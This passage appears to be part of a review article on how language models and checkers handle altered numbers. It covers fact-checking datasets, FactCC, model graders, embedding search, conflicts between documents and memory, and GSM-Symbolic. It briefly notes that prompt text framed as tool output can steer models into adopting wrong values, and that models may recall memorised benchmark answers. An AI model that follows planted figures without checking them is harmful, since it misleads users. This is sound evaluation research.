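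None of these edits test whether a model detects a correct number attached to the wrong thing, as in the claim about the $794 tax increase. *NumTrace* (2026) checks for this separately in figures from answers by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to questions about company filings. It checks whether the digits match the source, whether the number refers to what the sentence states, and whether an authoritative source supports both. Judging someone else's claim is a different task, but the same three checks would make a claim test more complete.

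### Changing the evidence instead

Researchers can also keep the claim and change the evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay did this in 2021 with VitaminC, a dataset built largely from real edits to Wikipedia. It pairs a claim with the versions of a sentence from before and after an edit. One version supports the claim and the other contradicts it, so a model can't get both right from the claim alone. Close to half of the real edits change a number.

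Aarnes and Setty selected 5,227 pairs in which only a number in the evidence decides the verdict. They counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both versions correctly. This penalizes models that favor one verdict, and a model that always gives the same verdict scores 0%.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Both versions correct |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Changed claims from QuanTemp | 54.5% |
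| VitaminC | 96.6% |
| Both | 97.2% |

The version that did so well on changed claims did much worse than the untrained model here, partly because it accepted numbers that were merely close. For example, it judged that evidence of $24.9 million supported the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". In its training, the evidence and the claim had usually either matched or clearly differed, so it could succeed without learning what "more than" requires. Explaining this rule in the prompt raised its score only to 69.2%.

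The comparison slightly favours the untrained model, because it reasoned at length before answering while the trained versions gave only a verdict. Still, training on both datasets solved most of the problem. The version trained on both also got 98.2% of the QuanTemp test right, slightly more than the version trained on QuanTemp alone.

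## Do automatic checkers and search tools notice a changed number?

Many systems use a smaller program to check whether a text agrees with its source, rather than having a large model judge every claim. They often use another program to find the source. Older checkers learned from artificial errors that poorly matched real ones. Search tools compare texts mostly by topic, so changing a number has little effect on their results.

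### Training a checker on swapped numbers

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, introduced FactCC, a program that checks summaries of news articles. They had no large collection of summaries with labelled errors to train it on, so they had a program make one:

1. It takes a random sentence from an article. This is labelled consistent, since the article contains it.
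2. It rewords the sentence by translating it into another language and back. This is also labelled consistent.
3. It damages the sentence by negating it, changing a pronoun, or replacing a name or number with another from the same article. This is labelled inconsistent.

In one example, the program changed a lien of $12.6 million to one of $3.45 million. The new number also appears in the article, so a checker can't catch the error just by looking for numbers that are missing from the source. But the program grouped dates with all other numbers, so it could replace a year with a price, which makes a sentence odd as well as false.

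The researchers trained BERT on about a million of these examples, half of them inconsistent. They tested the resulting model, FactCC, on 503 hand-labelled sentences written by real summarisation programs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent sentences, was 74%. Two versions of BERT trained on existing datasets for related tasks scored about 52%, where guessing gives 50%. In another test, which paired correct sentences with incorrect ones, FactCC ranked the incorrect one higher 30% of the time, compared with 32% for the best earlier model.

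### Artificial errors and real ones

Two years later, Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, objected that errors made this way differ from the ones summarisers make. They trained three kinds of checker on FactCC-style errors and tested them on two collections of news summaries. The summaries in CNN/Daily Mail stay close to the wording of the article, while those in XSum compress a whole BBC article into one sentence. These are the ranges of balanced accuracy for the three checkers:

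| Errors in the test | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| New artificial errors of the same kind | 95–96% | 94–96% |
| Real errors by summarisers | 72–77% | 51–54% |

On XSum, checkers that caught nearly all the artificial errors were close to guessing on the real ones.

One reason is that FactCC's swaps only use names and numbers from the article. Goyal and Durrett examined 100 XSum summaries by BART, a strong summariser at the time, and found that 60% of its errors added information that wasn't in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences. For instance, a summariser wrote that two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

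Real date errors can also come from shortening a date. An article in the FactCC study dates the video game *Space Invaders* to the late 1970s, and a summariser turned this into 1970. A swap would produce that error only if 1970 appeared elsewhere in the article.

Wrong training labels may be a second cause of the XSum result. The artificial errors there start from the reference summaries, which the training treats as correct. Earlier work found unsupported information in about three quarters of those summaries, so many of the labels were probably wrong.

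Goyal and Durrett also trained checkers on artificial errors written by a model. They used the model's tenth-best paraphrase of each summary, assuming it would often contain a mistake. These checkers did no better on XSum, scoring 52% to 54%. Training on 2,000 real summaries with hand-marked errors raised the best score to 79%, but the best of those checkers scored only 56% on CNN/Daily Mail. A checker's accuracy therefore seems to depend on whether its training errors resemble the errors it meets in use, and training on real errors from one collection can work as poorly on another as training on artificial ones.

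This is a good argument against using swaps to estimate how many errors a checker will catch in practice. It is weaker evidence about numbers in particular, because the study counts names, quantities and dates as one category and doesn't report how often the checkers missed a wrong number.

Even a score of 74% can mean that most warnings are false when errors are rare. Only 14% of the summaries in FactCC's validation set contained an error. If a checker correctly judged 74% of the right sentences and 74% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 sentences it would flag about 10 of the 14 wrong ones and 22 of the 86 right ones, so about two out of three warnings would be false.

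Number edits can still help as part of a larger training set. Wang and colleagues trained a replacement for AlignScore, the checker that rejected a correct elevation written without a comma. Their training data was cleaner and included edited names and numbers. Some of these edits left the correct label unchanged. The new checker scored the same claim 0.94 with the comma and 0.86 without it. Over four groups of tests, the edits raised the average area under the ROC curve only from 82.3 to 83.1, so they seem to fix a specific weakness more than they improve checking overall.

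### Why swapped numbers are easy to reject

A language model can also serve as a checker without training for the task, if we compare the probabilities it gives to two summaries of the same article. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) did this with 23 models, from 1 billion to 176 billion parameters. One summary in each pair was written by a human, and they had checked it and corrected it if necessary. The other contained an error, made either by FactCC's method or by a summarisation model.

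By log probability, the models nearly always preferred the correct summary to one with a swapped value. On XSum they did so for 91% to 100% of date swaps and 84% to 99% of number swaps. But log probability was not the study's main measure. That was pointwise mutual information (PMI) per token, which subtracts the summary's log probability without the article:

score = [log P(s | d) − log P(s)] / T

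Here s is the summary, d is the article and T is the number of tokens in the summary. The results by this measure were much worse. The table gives the percentage of XSum pairs in which four of the models preferred the correct summary, with both measures averaged over tokens:

| Model | Dates, log probability | Dates, PMI | Numbers, log probability | Numbers, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4 | 60.0 | 86.8 | 41.2 |
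| BLOOM | 98.2 | 60.0 | 92.6 | 67.6 |
| OPT-175B | 100.0 | 56.4 | 92.6 | 61.8 |
| T0 | 100.0 | 85.5 | 97.1 | 92.6 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 55 date pairs and 68 number pairs, so BLOOM's 60% on dates could easily be chance. T0's training data included XSum, which may have raised its scores.

Tam and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagree because swapped summaries often read badly. A model gives an awkward summary a low log probability whether or not it matches the article, and the subtraction in PMI removes much of that effect.

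Errors written by models don't have this problem, because a summariser writes what it finds probable. The results for BLOOM show how much this matters. The figures are the percentage of XSum pairs in which it preferred the human-written summary, and the first row covers all of FactCC's edits, including negations and swapped names:

| Other summary in the pair | Log probability per token | PMI per token |
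|---|---|---|
| Wrong, made by FactCC's edits | 97.8 | 75.1 |
| Wrong, written by a summariser | 32.1 | 72.4 |
| Correct, written by a summariser | 24.3 | 46.2 |

BLOOM gave almost every edited summary a lower log probability than the correct one, but it gave the summariser's wrong version a higher log probability than the correct one about two times in three. This is partly because its log probabilities mostly reflect the style of the text. Even when both summaries were correct (last row), BLOOM scored the summariser's version higher about three times in four. When summaries are scored by PMI, edited ones are hardly easier to reject than model-written ones.

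PMI can also favor a wrong number because it appears in the article. In an invented example, an article mentions two injured people and a stadium with 3,417 seats, and a swap changes "two people were injured" to "3,417 people were injured". Without the article, a model gives "two" a probability of 0.1 and "3,417" a probability of 0.0001. With the article, these rise to 0.5 and 0.01. The right number is still 50 times as likely as the wrong one. But the article made "two" only 5 times as likely as before, and "3,417" 100 times as likely, so PMI is higher for the wrong number. Swapped values that come from the article could often have this advantage. It may be why GPT-2 XL scored below 50% on numbers, although with 68 pairs that could also be chance.

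A fairer test would keep the summary fixed and change the number in the article, as VitaminC does with its evidence. How fluent or unusual the summary is would then affect the results for both versions of the article equally.

This method does even worse with text copied from the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, some of the wrong summaries consist of sentences taken word for word from the article but misleading out of context. One quotes a gas company's statement right after its regulator's, so "we" seems to mean the regulator, even though every figure matches the source. BLOOM ranked the correct summary above a misleading copy in fewer than 10% of pairs.

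### Models as graders

Developers now often have a language model grade an answer directly. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these grades fall as answers get worse. The researchers took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a reference answer, and had a language model write five versions of each answer. A0 is a faithful paraphrase, and each version from A1 to A4 keeps the previous version's errors and adds more.

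In the study's main example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. The answer describes the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776. Version A1 changes the date to 5 August 1776, and A2 also changes the year to 1781. Later versions call Independence Day an unofficial event and finally replace British rule with Spanish rule.

The study compares three methods:

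- A model reads the question, the answer and the reference, and gives a score from 1 to 5.
- RAGAS, a widely used set of evaluation tools, has a model split the answer and the reference into single claims and check them against each other. The score depends on how many claims match.
- A cheaper variant has a model split the text, but leaves the comparison to a small classifier.

A perfect method would have a correlation of −1 between its score and the amount of error. Kendall's correlation uses only the order of the scores, while Pearson's also depends on how evenly they fall:

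| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grading, six open models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Splitting and classifier, two open models | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.94 and −0.96 |

The first two rows differ in both model and method. Llama 3.3 70B allows a cleaner comparison because it appears in both the first and the last row. Its Kendall correlation was −0.86 when it graded directly and −0.94 when it only split the text into claims. So the method seems to make a difference, though a smaller one than the full ranges suggest.

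The test also suits methods that count claims. Each version changes another group of facts, so a score based on the share of matching claims should fall steadily almost by design. A direct grader is told to look for the essential points, so it could reasonably treat some changes as minor. In the example, A1 to A3 still correctly say that the country had been under British rule, and only A4 answers the question incorrectly. A grader that kept its score high until A4 would do badly on this test but might be more useful to someone who wanted that answer.

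An altered date can also contradict the text around it. A1 still says that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2", which conflicts with the altered date, 5 August. A grader could notice this without looking at the reference.

Gharsallah and colleagues don't report results for dates and numbers separately, and they ran their experiments in 2025 on models that are now old. They also describe FBI, a 2024 test with 2,400 altered answers in 22 categories. On average, model graders missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases, but they did better when they had a reference answer.

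A grader is more useful if it can identify the error. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four large models, including GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model, to list every point on which a summary disagreed with its source. One example summary gives Neil Armstrong's and Buzz Aldrin's ages as 39 and the date of their Moon landing as 16 July 1969. According to the source, Armstrong was 38, and they launched on 16 July and landed four days later. Both wrong values appear in the source, so a checker has to identify what each one refers to.

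The best model's F1 score was 0.67. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model reports, and a perfect score is 1. The models often reported omissions as errors, although their instructions were to check only what the summary contained. They also tended to accept statements that were true but not in the source. If a summary adds the correct year of an event and the source gives no year, a model that learned the year in training may wrongly call the summary consistent.

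People miss such errors too. The researchers took summaries that earlier annotators had labelled, had a model suggest further errors, and checked its suggestions by hand, which raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had considered consistent, 128 contained at least one error, so a grader tested against the original labels would have lost points for finding real mistakes.

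These scores cover errors of every kind, so they don't measure how often graders miss a wrong number. NumPert and its follow-up test wrong numbers separately. GPT-5.4 Pro did well there on randomly replaced numbers, so a current model would probably be a better grader than the ones tested here.

### Search by vector

A checker can only compare a claim with the source it receives. Many systems find that source with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. The system computes vectors for all its documents in advance, computes one for the user's question, and returns the documents whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

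similarity(q, a) = q · a / (|q| |a|)

This is 1 if the vectors point the same way.

Deng and colleagues built EmbedNum-1K to test whether these vectors preserve information about numbers. Each of its 1,000 items has a finance question and two answers that differ only in a number. For example, the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" comes with one answer in which an investor owns 20% and another in which she owns 5%. A model gets the item right if the question's vector is more similar to the 20% answer's vector.

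Thirteen embedding models averaged 54% accuracy over 18 number formats, where guessing gives 50%. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and older, smaller kinds averaged 51%. The average was 62% on decimals such as 0.8, where the best model, NV-Embed-v2, reached 74%. It was exactly 50% on four-digit whole numbers. Accuracy fell as the numbers gained significant figures, and writing them as words helped most models only slightly. A model with extra training on financial text did no better than the one it was based on.

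It would be easy to conclude that the vectors ignore numbers, but the test asks for more than that. The vector for "over 15%" has to be closer to 20% than to 5%, so it has to respect an inequality. Half of the questions ask for a value above a threshold and half for one below it. We can see what this does to three simple ways of ranking the same two answers:

| Ranking rule | "Over 15%" | "Under 15%" |
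|---|---|---|
| Number nearest to 15 first | 20%, right | 20%, wrong |
| Larger number first | 20%, right | 20%, wrong |
| Larger first for "over", smaller first for "under" | 20%, right | 5%, right |

The first two rules depend entirely on the numbers, but each gets only one of these two questions right. Real models may use something like the second rule, because they were much more accurate on questions that asked for a larger value.

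The third rule always passes, even though it never uses the 15. In every item, one answer meets the condition and the other doesn't, so the right answer to an "over" question is always the larger number. A model can therefore pass without comparing either number to the threshold, which also makes the test easier than it looks.

There is direct evidence that the vectors contain the numbers. Deng and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover the number in an answer from the answer's vector, and concluded that this worked better for the older, smaller models. But the scores they report are all above 1, and R² can't be. They used an adjusted version,

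adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

where n is the number of test answers and p is the length of the vector. This only makes sense if n is larger than p + 1. The vectors here have 384 to 4,096 values, and the probe's test set was 30% of the data, which seems to mean 300 answers. The last term in brackets is then negative, so a worse fit gives a higher score.

If n was 300, we can undo the adjustment. The score of 1.01 for five of the larger models becomes an R² between about 0.81 and 0.94, while the 1.25 for RoBERTa, one of the older models, becomes about 0.61. This would reverse the published conclusion. The numbers are then easier to recover from the models that also did better at search, and most of the larger models seem to capture them fairly well.

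The number is a small part of what a sentence's vector represents. Deng and colleagues took one sentence about a shareholding, filled in every whole number from 1 to 1,000, and compared each version's vector with the next. The similarities were all close to 1, whereas vectors for the bare numbers differed more. Removing most of the context from the questions and answers also improved accuracy for most models. A search tool mainly has to find texts on the right topic, so it makes sense that the topic dominates.

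This matters less if the system passes several results to a language model. The 20% and 5% answers have nearly the same vector, so a search would probably return both, and the model could choose between them. The risk is greater with a collection of many near-identical texts, such as a company's reports for 20 different years, because the search may not return the right one. EmbedNum-1K can't be used to estimate that risk, because Deng and colleagues left out questions that compare dates. But these models did no better than guessing on four-digit numbers, which is how years are written.

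## If a document gives a changed figure, does the model follow the document or its memory?

If a search returns the wrong year's report, the figure in it may contradict what the model learned in training. To see which value a model gives, researchers first ask it a question without a document and treat the answer as the model's memory. They then ask again with a document in which they have changed the figure or year by a known amount. The second answer can match the document, the memory or neither.

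### ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used this design in *ClashEval* with six models and 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, years, names and places. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They replaced names and places with slightly, significantly or comically different ones.

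One question was when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. The correct answer is 1976, but GPT-4o answered 1975 without a document. When the document gave 1965, GPT-4o answered 1965. When the document gave 1899 or 2053, it answered 1975 again. When the document gave 1987, it answered 1977, which matches neither the document nor its earlier answer.

The main results cover cases in which only one of the two sources was right:

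| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right | Followed the document when only the document was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 37.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 79.3% | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 21.5 |

A model that ignored every document would never follow a wrong one, but it would be useless for questions about recent news. GPT-4o answered 9% of these correctly from memory and 97% with a correct document. The difference between how often a model follows correct documents and how often it follows wrong ones is therefore a better measure of judgement than either rate alone. It is still imperfect, because the two rates come from different questions, and a model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong.

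### The size of the change and the model's confidence

The further the altered value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. A model can reject a large alteration without remembering the exact value. For example, it could reject 2053 as the year Thompson became a committee chairman because the date is implausible, even if it had no information about Thompson. Small alterations are therefore a better test of memory than large ones.

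Models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their original answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer given without a document. For each 10-percentage-point rise in this probability, models followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest of these slopes, a model with complete confidence would follow the document only 45 points less often than one with none.

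Wu and colleagues' remedy uses the same probabilities. The model answers once with the document and once without it, and a program keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. Answers based on a document tend to have very high probabilities whether or not they are right, so the researchers also compared percentiles, ranking each answer's probability among answers produced the same way. This raised accuracy to 75.4%.

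With the percentile version, errors from trusting a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of all cases, but errors from trusting a wrong memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Wrong documents make up half of the weight in this test, a far larger share than most users would meet. If we reweight these figures, the percentile version reduces the total of the two errors only if the document is the wrong source in at least about a quarter of such conflicts.

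### Newer models and the wording of the prompt

Models from 2025 and 2026 can follow a false statement even more readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before a question, such as a wrong name for a film's director. The test used 450 facts, mostly about creative works. In a second version, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In a third, with 100 of the facts, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. These are the rates at which models gave the false answer:

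| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The models adopted false answers even for facts they knew, so gaps in their knowledge don't explain the result. GPT-5.5 knew only 62% of these facts and Claude 52%. When the prompt restated the model's own answer and then gave the false sentence, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer for 98% of the facts it had known and Claude for 93%.

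The low rates in the last column suggest a different explanation. A person who writes "The director of this film is X. Who directed this film?" seems to be setting a reading exercise where X is the right answer, so a model that answers X hasn't necessarily accepted the claim as true.

Instructions don't always work so well, though. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to ignore a whole passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

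Small changes in wording can matter as much as explicit instructions. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?". Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed by 95 percentage points how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital. So one prompt can't show how much a model relies on its memory in general.

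### A law for combining memory and evidence

A rate of following documents doesn't tell us how a model combines the two sources. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for this. They tested it with more than ten million trials on twelve open models, mainly using arithmetic, where "memory" means the answer the model would give without help. Let q(y) be the probability of answer y before the model sees any evidence, and p(y) its probability afterwards. Then

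p(y) ∝ q(y)^w × b(y)

The weight on the model's earlier probabilities is w. The boost b(y) is 1 for every answer y except the one given in the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1, and b depends only on how reliable the source is and which errors it tends to make.

Their example is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose a model assigns invented probabilities of 0.64 to 127, 0.25 to 137 and 0.11 to 138, and a calculator then reports a wrong answer. If we expect the calculator to be right two times in three, with its errors split evenly between the other two answers, b is 4.

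With w = 0.5, we take the square roots of the three probabilities, which are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33. If the calculator reports 137, we multiply 0.5 by 4 to get 2 and divide each number by the total, 3.13. The table gives the results in per cent:

| Answer | Before | 137 reported, w = 1 | 137 reported, w = 0.5 | 138 reported, w = 1 | 138 reported, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 64 | 37 | 26 | 48 | 30 |
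| 137 | 25 | 57 | 64 | 19 | 19 |
| 138 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

The model is more likely to accept a report of 137 than a report of 138 because it already gave 137 a higher probability. The lower weight matters most when the document reports 138. A model that followed Bayes' rule would still rank 127 highest, but with w = 0.5 the model switches to 138, even though it had given that figure a low probability.

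To estimate w, Kawada and Kellis showed a model different wrong values v for the same problem and compared each with the true answer t:

log [p(v) / p(t)] = w × log [q(v) / q(t)] + log b(v)

The slope of this line, w, was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested on arithmetic, so every model gave its earlier probabilities less weight than Bayes' rule would. The boosts were also much larger than 4, ranging from 7 to 36 on a natural log scale. Even a boost of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100.

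Kawada and Kellis treat w = 1 as the rational value, which assumes that the model's own probabilities should be taken at face value. They chose problems that each model solved only some of the time. On 77% to 96% of these, depending on the model, the most common wrong answer was initially more probable than the right one, and the median gap was a factor of at least 18. It seems sensible to put less weight on probabilities that so often strongly favor a wrong answer.

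The formula is also only approximate, because showing one value shifted the odds among the other answers too.

### Users and tools

The weight of a model's earlier preference between the true answer and the proposed one depended on who seemed to supply the proposed value. The weight was between 0.30 and 0.85 when a user stated the value and between 0.00 and 0.44 when the value appeared as a tool's output, and it was lower for the tool in all nine models. Gemma 4 E4B had a weight of 0.60 for a user's statement and 0.00 for a tool's output, so its earlier preference had no effect once a tool had reported a value.

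This is harder to justify than a low weight in general. Under Bayes' rule, a more reliable source should raise the probability of the figure it gives by more, but the weight on the model's earlier probabilities should stay the same.

The models also could not verify the source. They adopted a wrong value more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", by a median of about 18 percentage points. Anyone who can write text into the prompt can exploit this.

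### Copying and recall inside the model

Some attention heads copy words from the prompt, and others make the model more likely to output the fact it has stored. One explanation for the second kind was that they suppress statements that contradict stored facts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt contained the word "Redefine", a false statement, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then the same statement without its last word, which the model had to fill in.

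The test used 10,000 facts that GPT-2 completed correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. When a false statement was added, GPT-2 gave the true answer 412 times. Multiplying the attention that two attention heads pay to the false word by 10 raised this to 5,274.

They then replaced the false statement with the true one. Strengthening the heads lowered GPT-2's share of correct answers to below 70%, which should not have happened if the heads suppressed only falsehoods. The heads apparently suppress copying in general, whether the copied word is true or false.

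Even the improvement in the first experiment came partly from copying. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time when that answer was part of the subject's name, as "Toyota" is in "Toyota Camry", but only 23% when it wasn't.

The heads' effects also varied with the type of answer. One head in Pythia promoted the false statement for places and the stored fact for languages. Most of the prompts were about places, languages and organisations, so the same heads may not matter for years and quantities.

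The model seems to choose between the document and its memory in its later layers. Fouilhé and colleagues could detect a clear preference for one answer only in the second half of the layers. In arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis found that the position of the supplied value influenced the answer most until about 80% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, after which the answer's own position mattered more.

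### When is it right to follow the document?

A document that contradicts a model may be newer than the model's training data. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the football World Cup title, which Argentina held until Spain won the 2026 final. A model trained before the final should accept a report of the result.

Suppose that the document is right with probability d and the model's memory with probability m, independently of each other. If they disagree, the odds that the document is the right one are

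d(1 − m) : m(1 − d)

These odds favour the document whenever d is greater than m. If d is 95%, they are nearly five to one for the document when m is 80%, but about five to one for the memory when m is 99%. A model that followed a wrong document in ClashEval may therefore have been using a reasonable rule. A maximum dose 20% above the remembered one, for example, could come from a revised guideline.

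Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, derive a similar rule for tools, under which a model should revise its answer only if it expects the tool to support the right answer more strongly than the model already does. They compared Qwen3-Coder-30B's answers with and without tools. When the model initially supported the right answer more strongly than they estimated the tool did, 15.2% of answers changed from right to wrong, compared with 0.5% in the other cases. Part of this gap is inevitable, because an answer must start out right to become wrong. But when they randomly reassigned the changes in support among the questions, the right answer fell below 50% probability in only 6.1% of the first group, compared with 15.3% in the real data.

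The model can also report the disagreement instead of choosing one figure without comment, and this is often the most useful response. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, questions that all five could answer, along with documents that argued for a wrong answer. In multiple-choice tests, most responses adopted the document's answer, and only about a third mentioned a conflict. In more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

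The conflict often appeared in the reasoning traces of Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models but not in their answers. Luo and colleagues excluded questions whose wrong answer was just a numerical error, so these rates may not apply to changed figures. A single altered digit in an otherwise accurate document could be even harder to detect.

### Telling judgement from copying

As with true and false claims, a fair test needs both right and wrong documents, which ClashEval has. Other changes to the test also separate a model that copies from one that weighs the two sources:

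| Change to the test | Model that copies | Model that weighs both sources |
|---|---|---|
| The altered value is further from the truth | Same rate of following | Lower rate |
| The model knows the fact better | Same rate | Lower rate |
| The source is newer or more reliable | Same rate | Higher rate |
| The number belongs to a different question | Still repeats it | Ignores it |

Models do not appear to simply copy the document, since they follow it less often when they know the fact well. Jeripity Venkata found that after Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given its own answer, it switched to the false answer it was shown for 95% of the least popular facts and 72% of the most popular ones.

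For the last change in the table, Kawada and Kellis kept a wrong number in the same place in the prompt but said it was the answer to an unrelated problem. Llama 3.1 8B then gave that number 33% of the time, down from 86%. Most of its errors therefore depended on the number being offered as an answer to the problem being asked, but in a third of cases the number's presence was apparently enough.

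Researchers should also check that the model knows the fact. The smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested seemed to follow false statements about authors very faithfully, but many of them couldn't name a single author correctly without the false statement. For dates, it would also be useful to put a publication date on the document and vary it. A model should accept a new office-holder more readily from a document dated after the model's training data ended than from an older one.

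Finally, researchers can ask the model to judge the proposed value separately. Kawada and Kellis did this with logic puzzles in which a model can check a proposed solution clause by clause. Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong solution when asked to check it, but adopted all of them when they came as suggestions from a user or tool. Each of the twelve models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions it had rejected.

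The models were allowed to write out their working when they checked a solution, so this may not be a complete failure to use good judgement. When they had to give a one-word verdict instead, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the study's science problems, most models wrote almost no working before adopting a suggested answer, even when free to do so. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, and it adopted 45% of the wrong answers when it wrote the least working and 21% when it wrote the most. For some models, the problem may therefore be that they don't check a supplied value unless asked.

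## Do answers to word problems follow when the numbers change?

When a document gives a changed figure, a model can produce the new answer by copying it. In a word problem, the answer usually isn't in the text, so the model has to calculate it or, if the problem comes from a published test, may recall the answer from training. Changing the numbers makes the published answer wrong, which distinguishes calculation from recall.

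GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems from 2021. In one of them, a child has some building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the number of toys to a known total. The question is how many balls were in the tube:

balls = total − (blocks + animals + rings)

The second column below has the published values, and the third has a set of invented ones:

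| | Published | New |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 31 | 40 |
| Animals | 8 | 25 |
| Rings | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 215 |
| Balls (answer) | 14 | 120 |

If changing the numbers in a problem changes the correct answer from 14 to 120, a model that calculates correctly will give 14 and then 120, while a model that recalls the published answer will give 14 both times. Accuracy alone can't distinguish recall from a calculation error, but the old-answer share (the proportion of edited problems that still get the original answer) can help.

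A correct answer to the new version shows that the model didn't just recall the number 14, but not how it found the method. A model will pass if it has learned from thousands of similar problems to subtract the known items from the total. It is debatable whether that counts as reasoning, since people learn school maths in much the same way.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates like the one above, with a range for each number and conditions such as a whole-number answer. They generated 50 versions of each template with new names and numbers, giving 50 sets of 100 problems. They reviewed ten versions of every template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

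They tested 25 models, which saw eight worked examples and wrote out their steps before answering. These are some of the results, as the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | 100 original problems | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 |
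| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 |

The researchers found that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their scores on the new sets. Scores stayed closer to the original when only the names changed. The researchers suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training. They went further and hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce solution steps from their training data.

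Changing the numbers in a problem lowers accuracy more than changing the names. This may be because models recall published answers, which stay correct when only the names change, or because the new numbers are harder to calculate with. Measuring how often models give the original answer after the numbers change could help decide between these explanations, but GSM-Symbolic reports accuracy instead.

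The study also made problems longer by adding clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute at first and $0.50 after ten minutes. A longer version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the longest also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one added clause and 44.8% with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that accuracy fell faster with each clause, which they see as a sign of pattern matching. But a discount that depends on the size of the bill is probably harder than an ordinary step, so difficulty may have grown faster than length. OpenAI's o1-preview hardly changed, and scored 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% as the problems got longer.

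Some of the published scores also look like errors. In five cases, the results list the same accuracy and standard deviation on the new problems for a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Gemma 7B's reported accuracy fell from 50.0% to 25.6%, the largest drop in the study, and its tuned version's fell from 33.0% to the same 25.6%. A later replication found almost no drop for the base model, from 48.0% to 47.7%.

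### How much of the drop could be chance?

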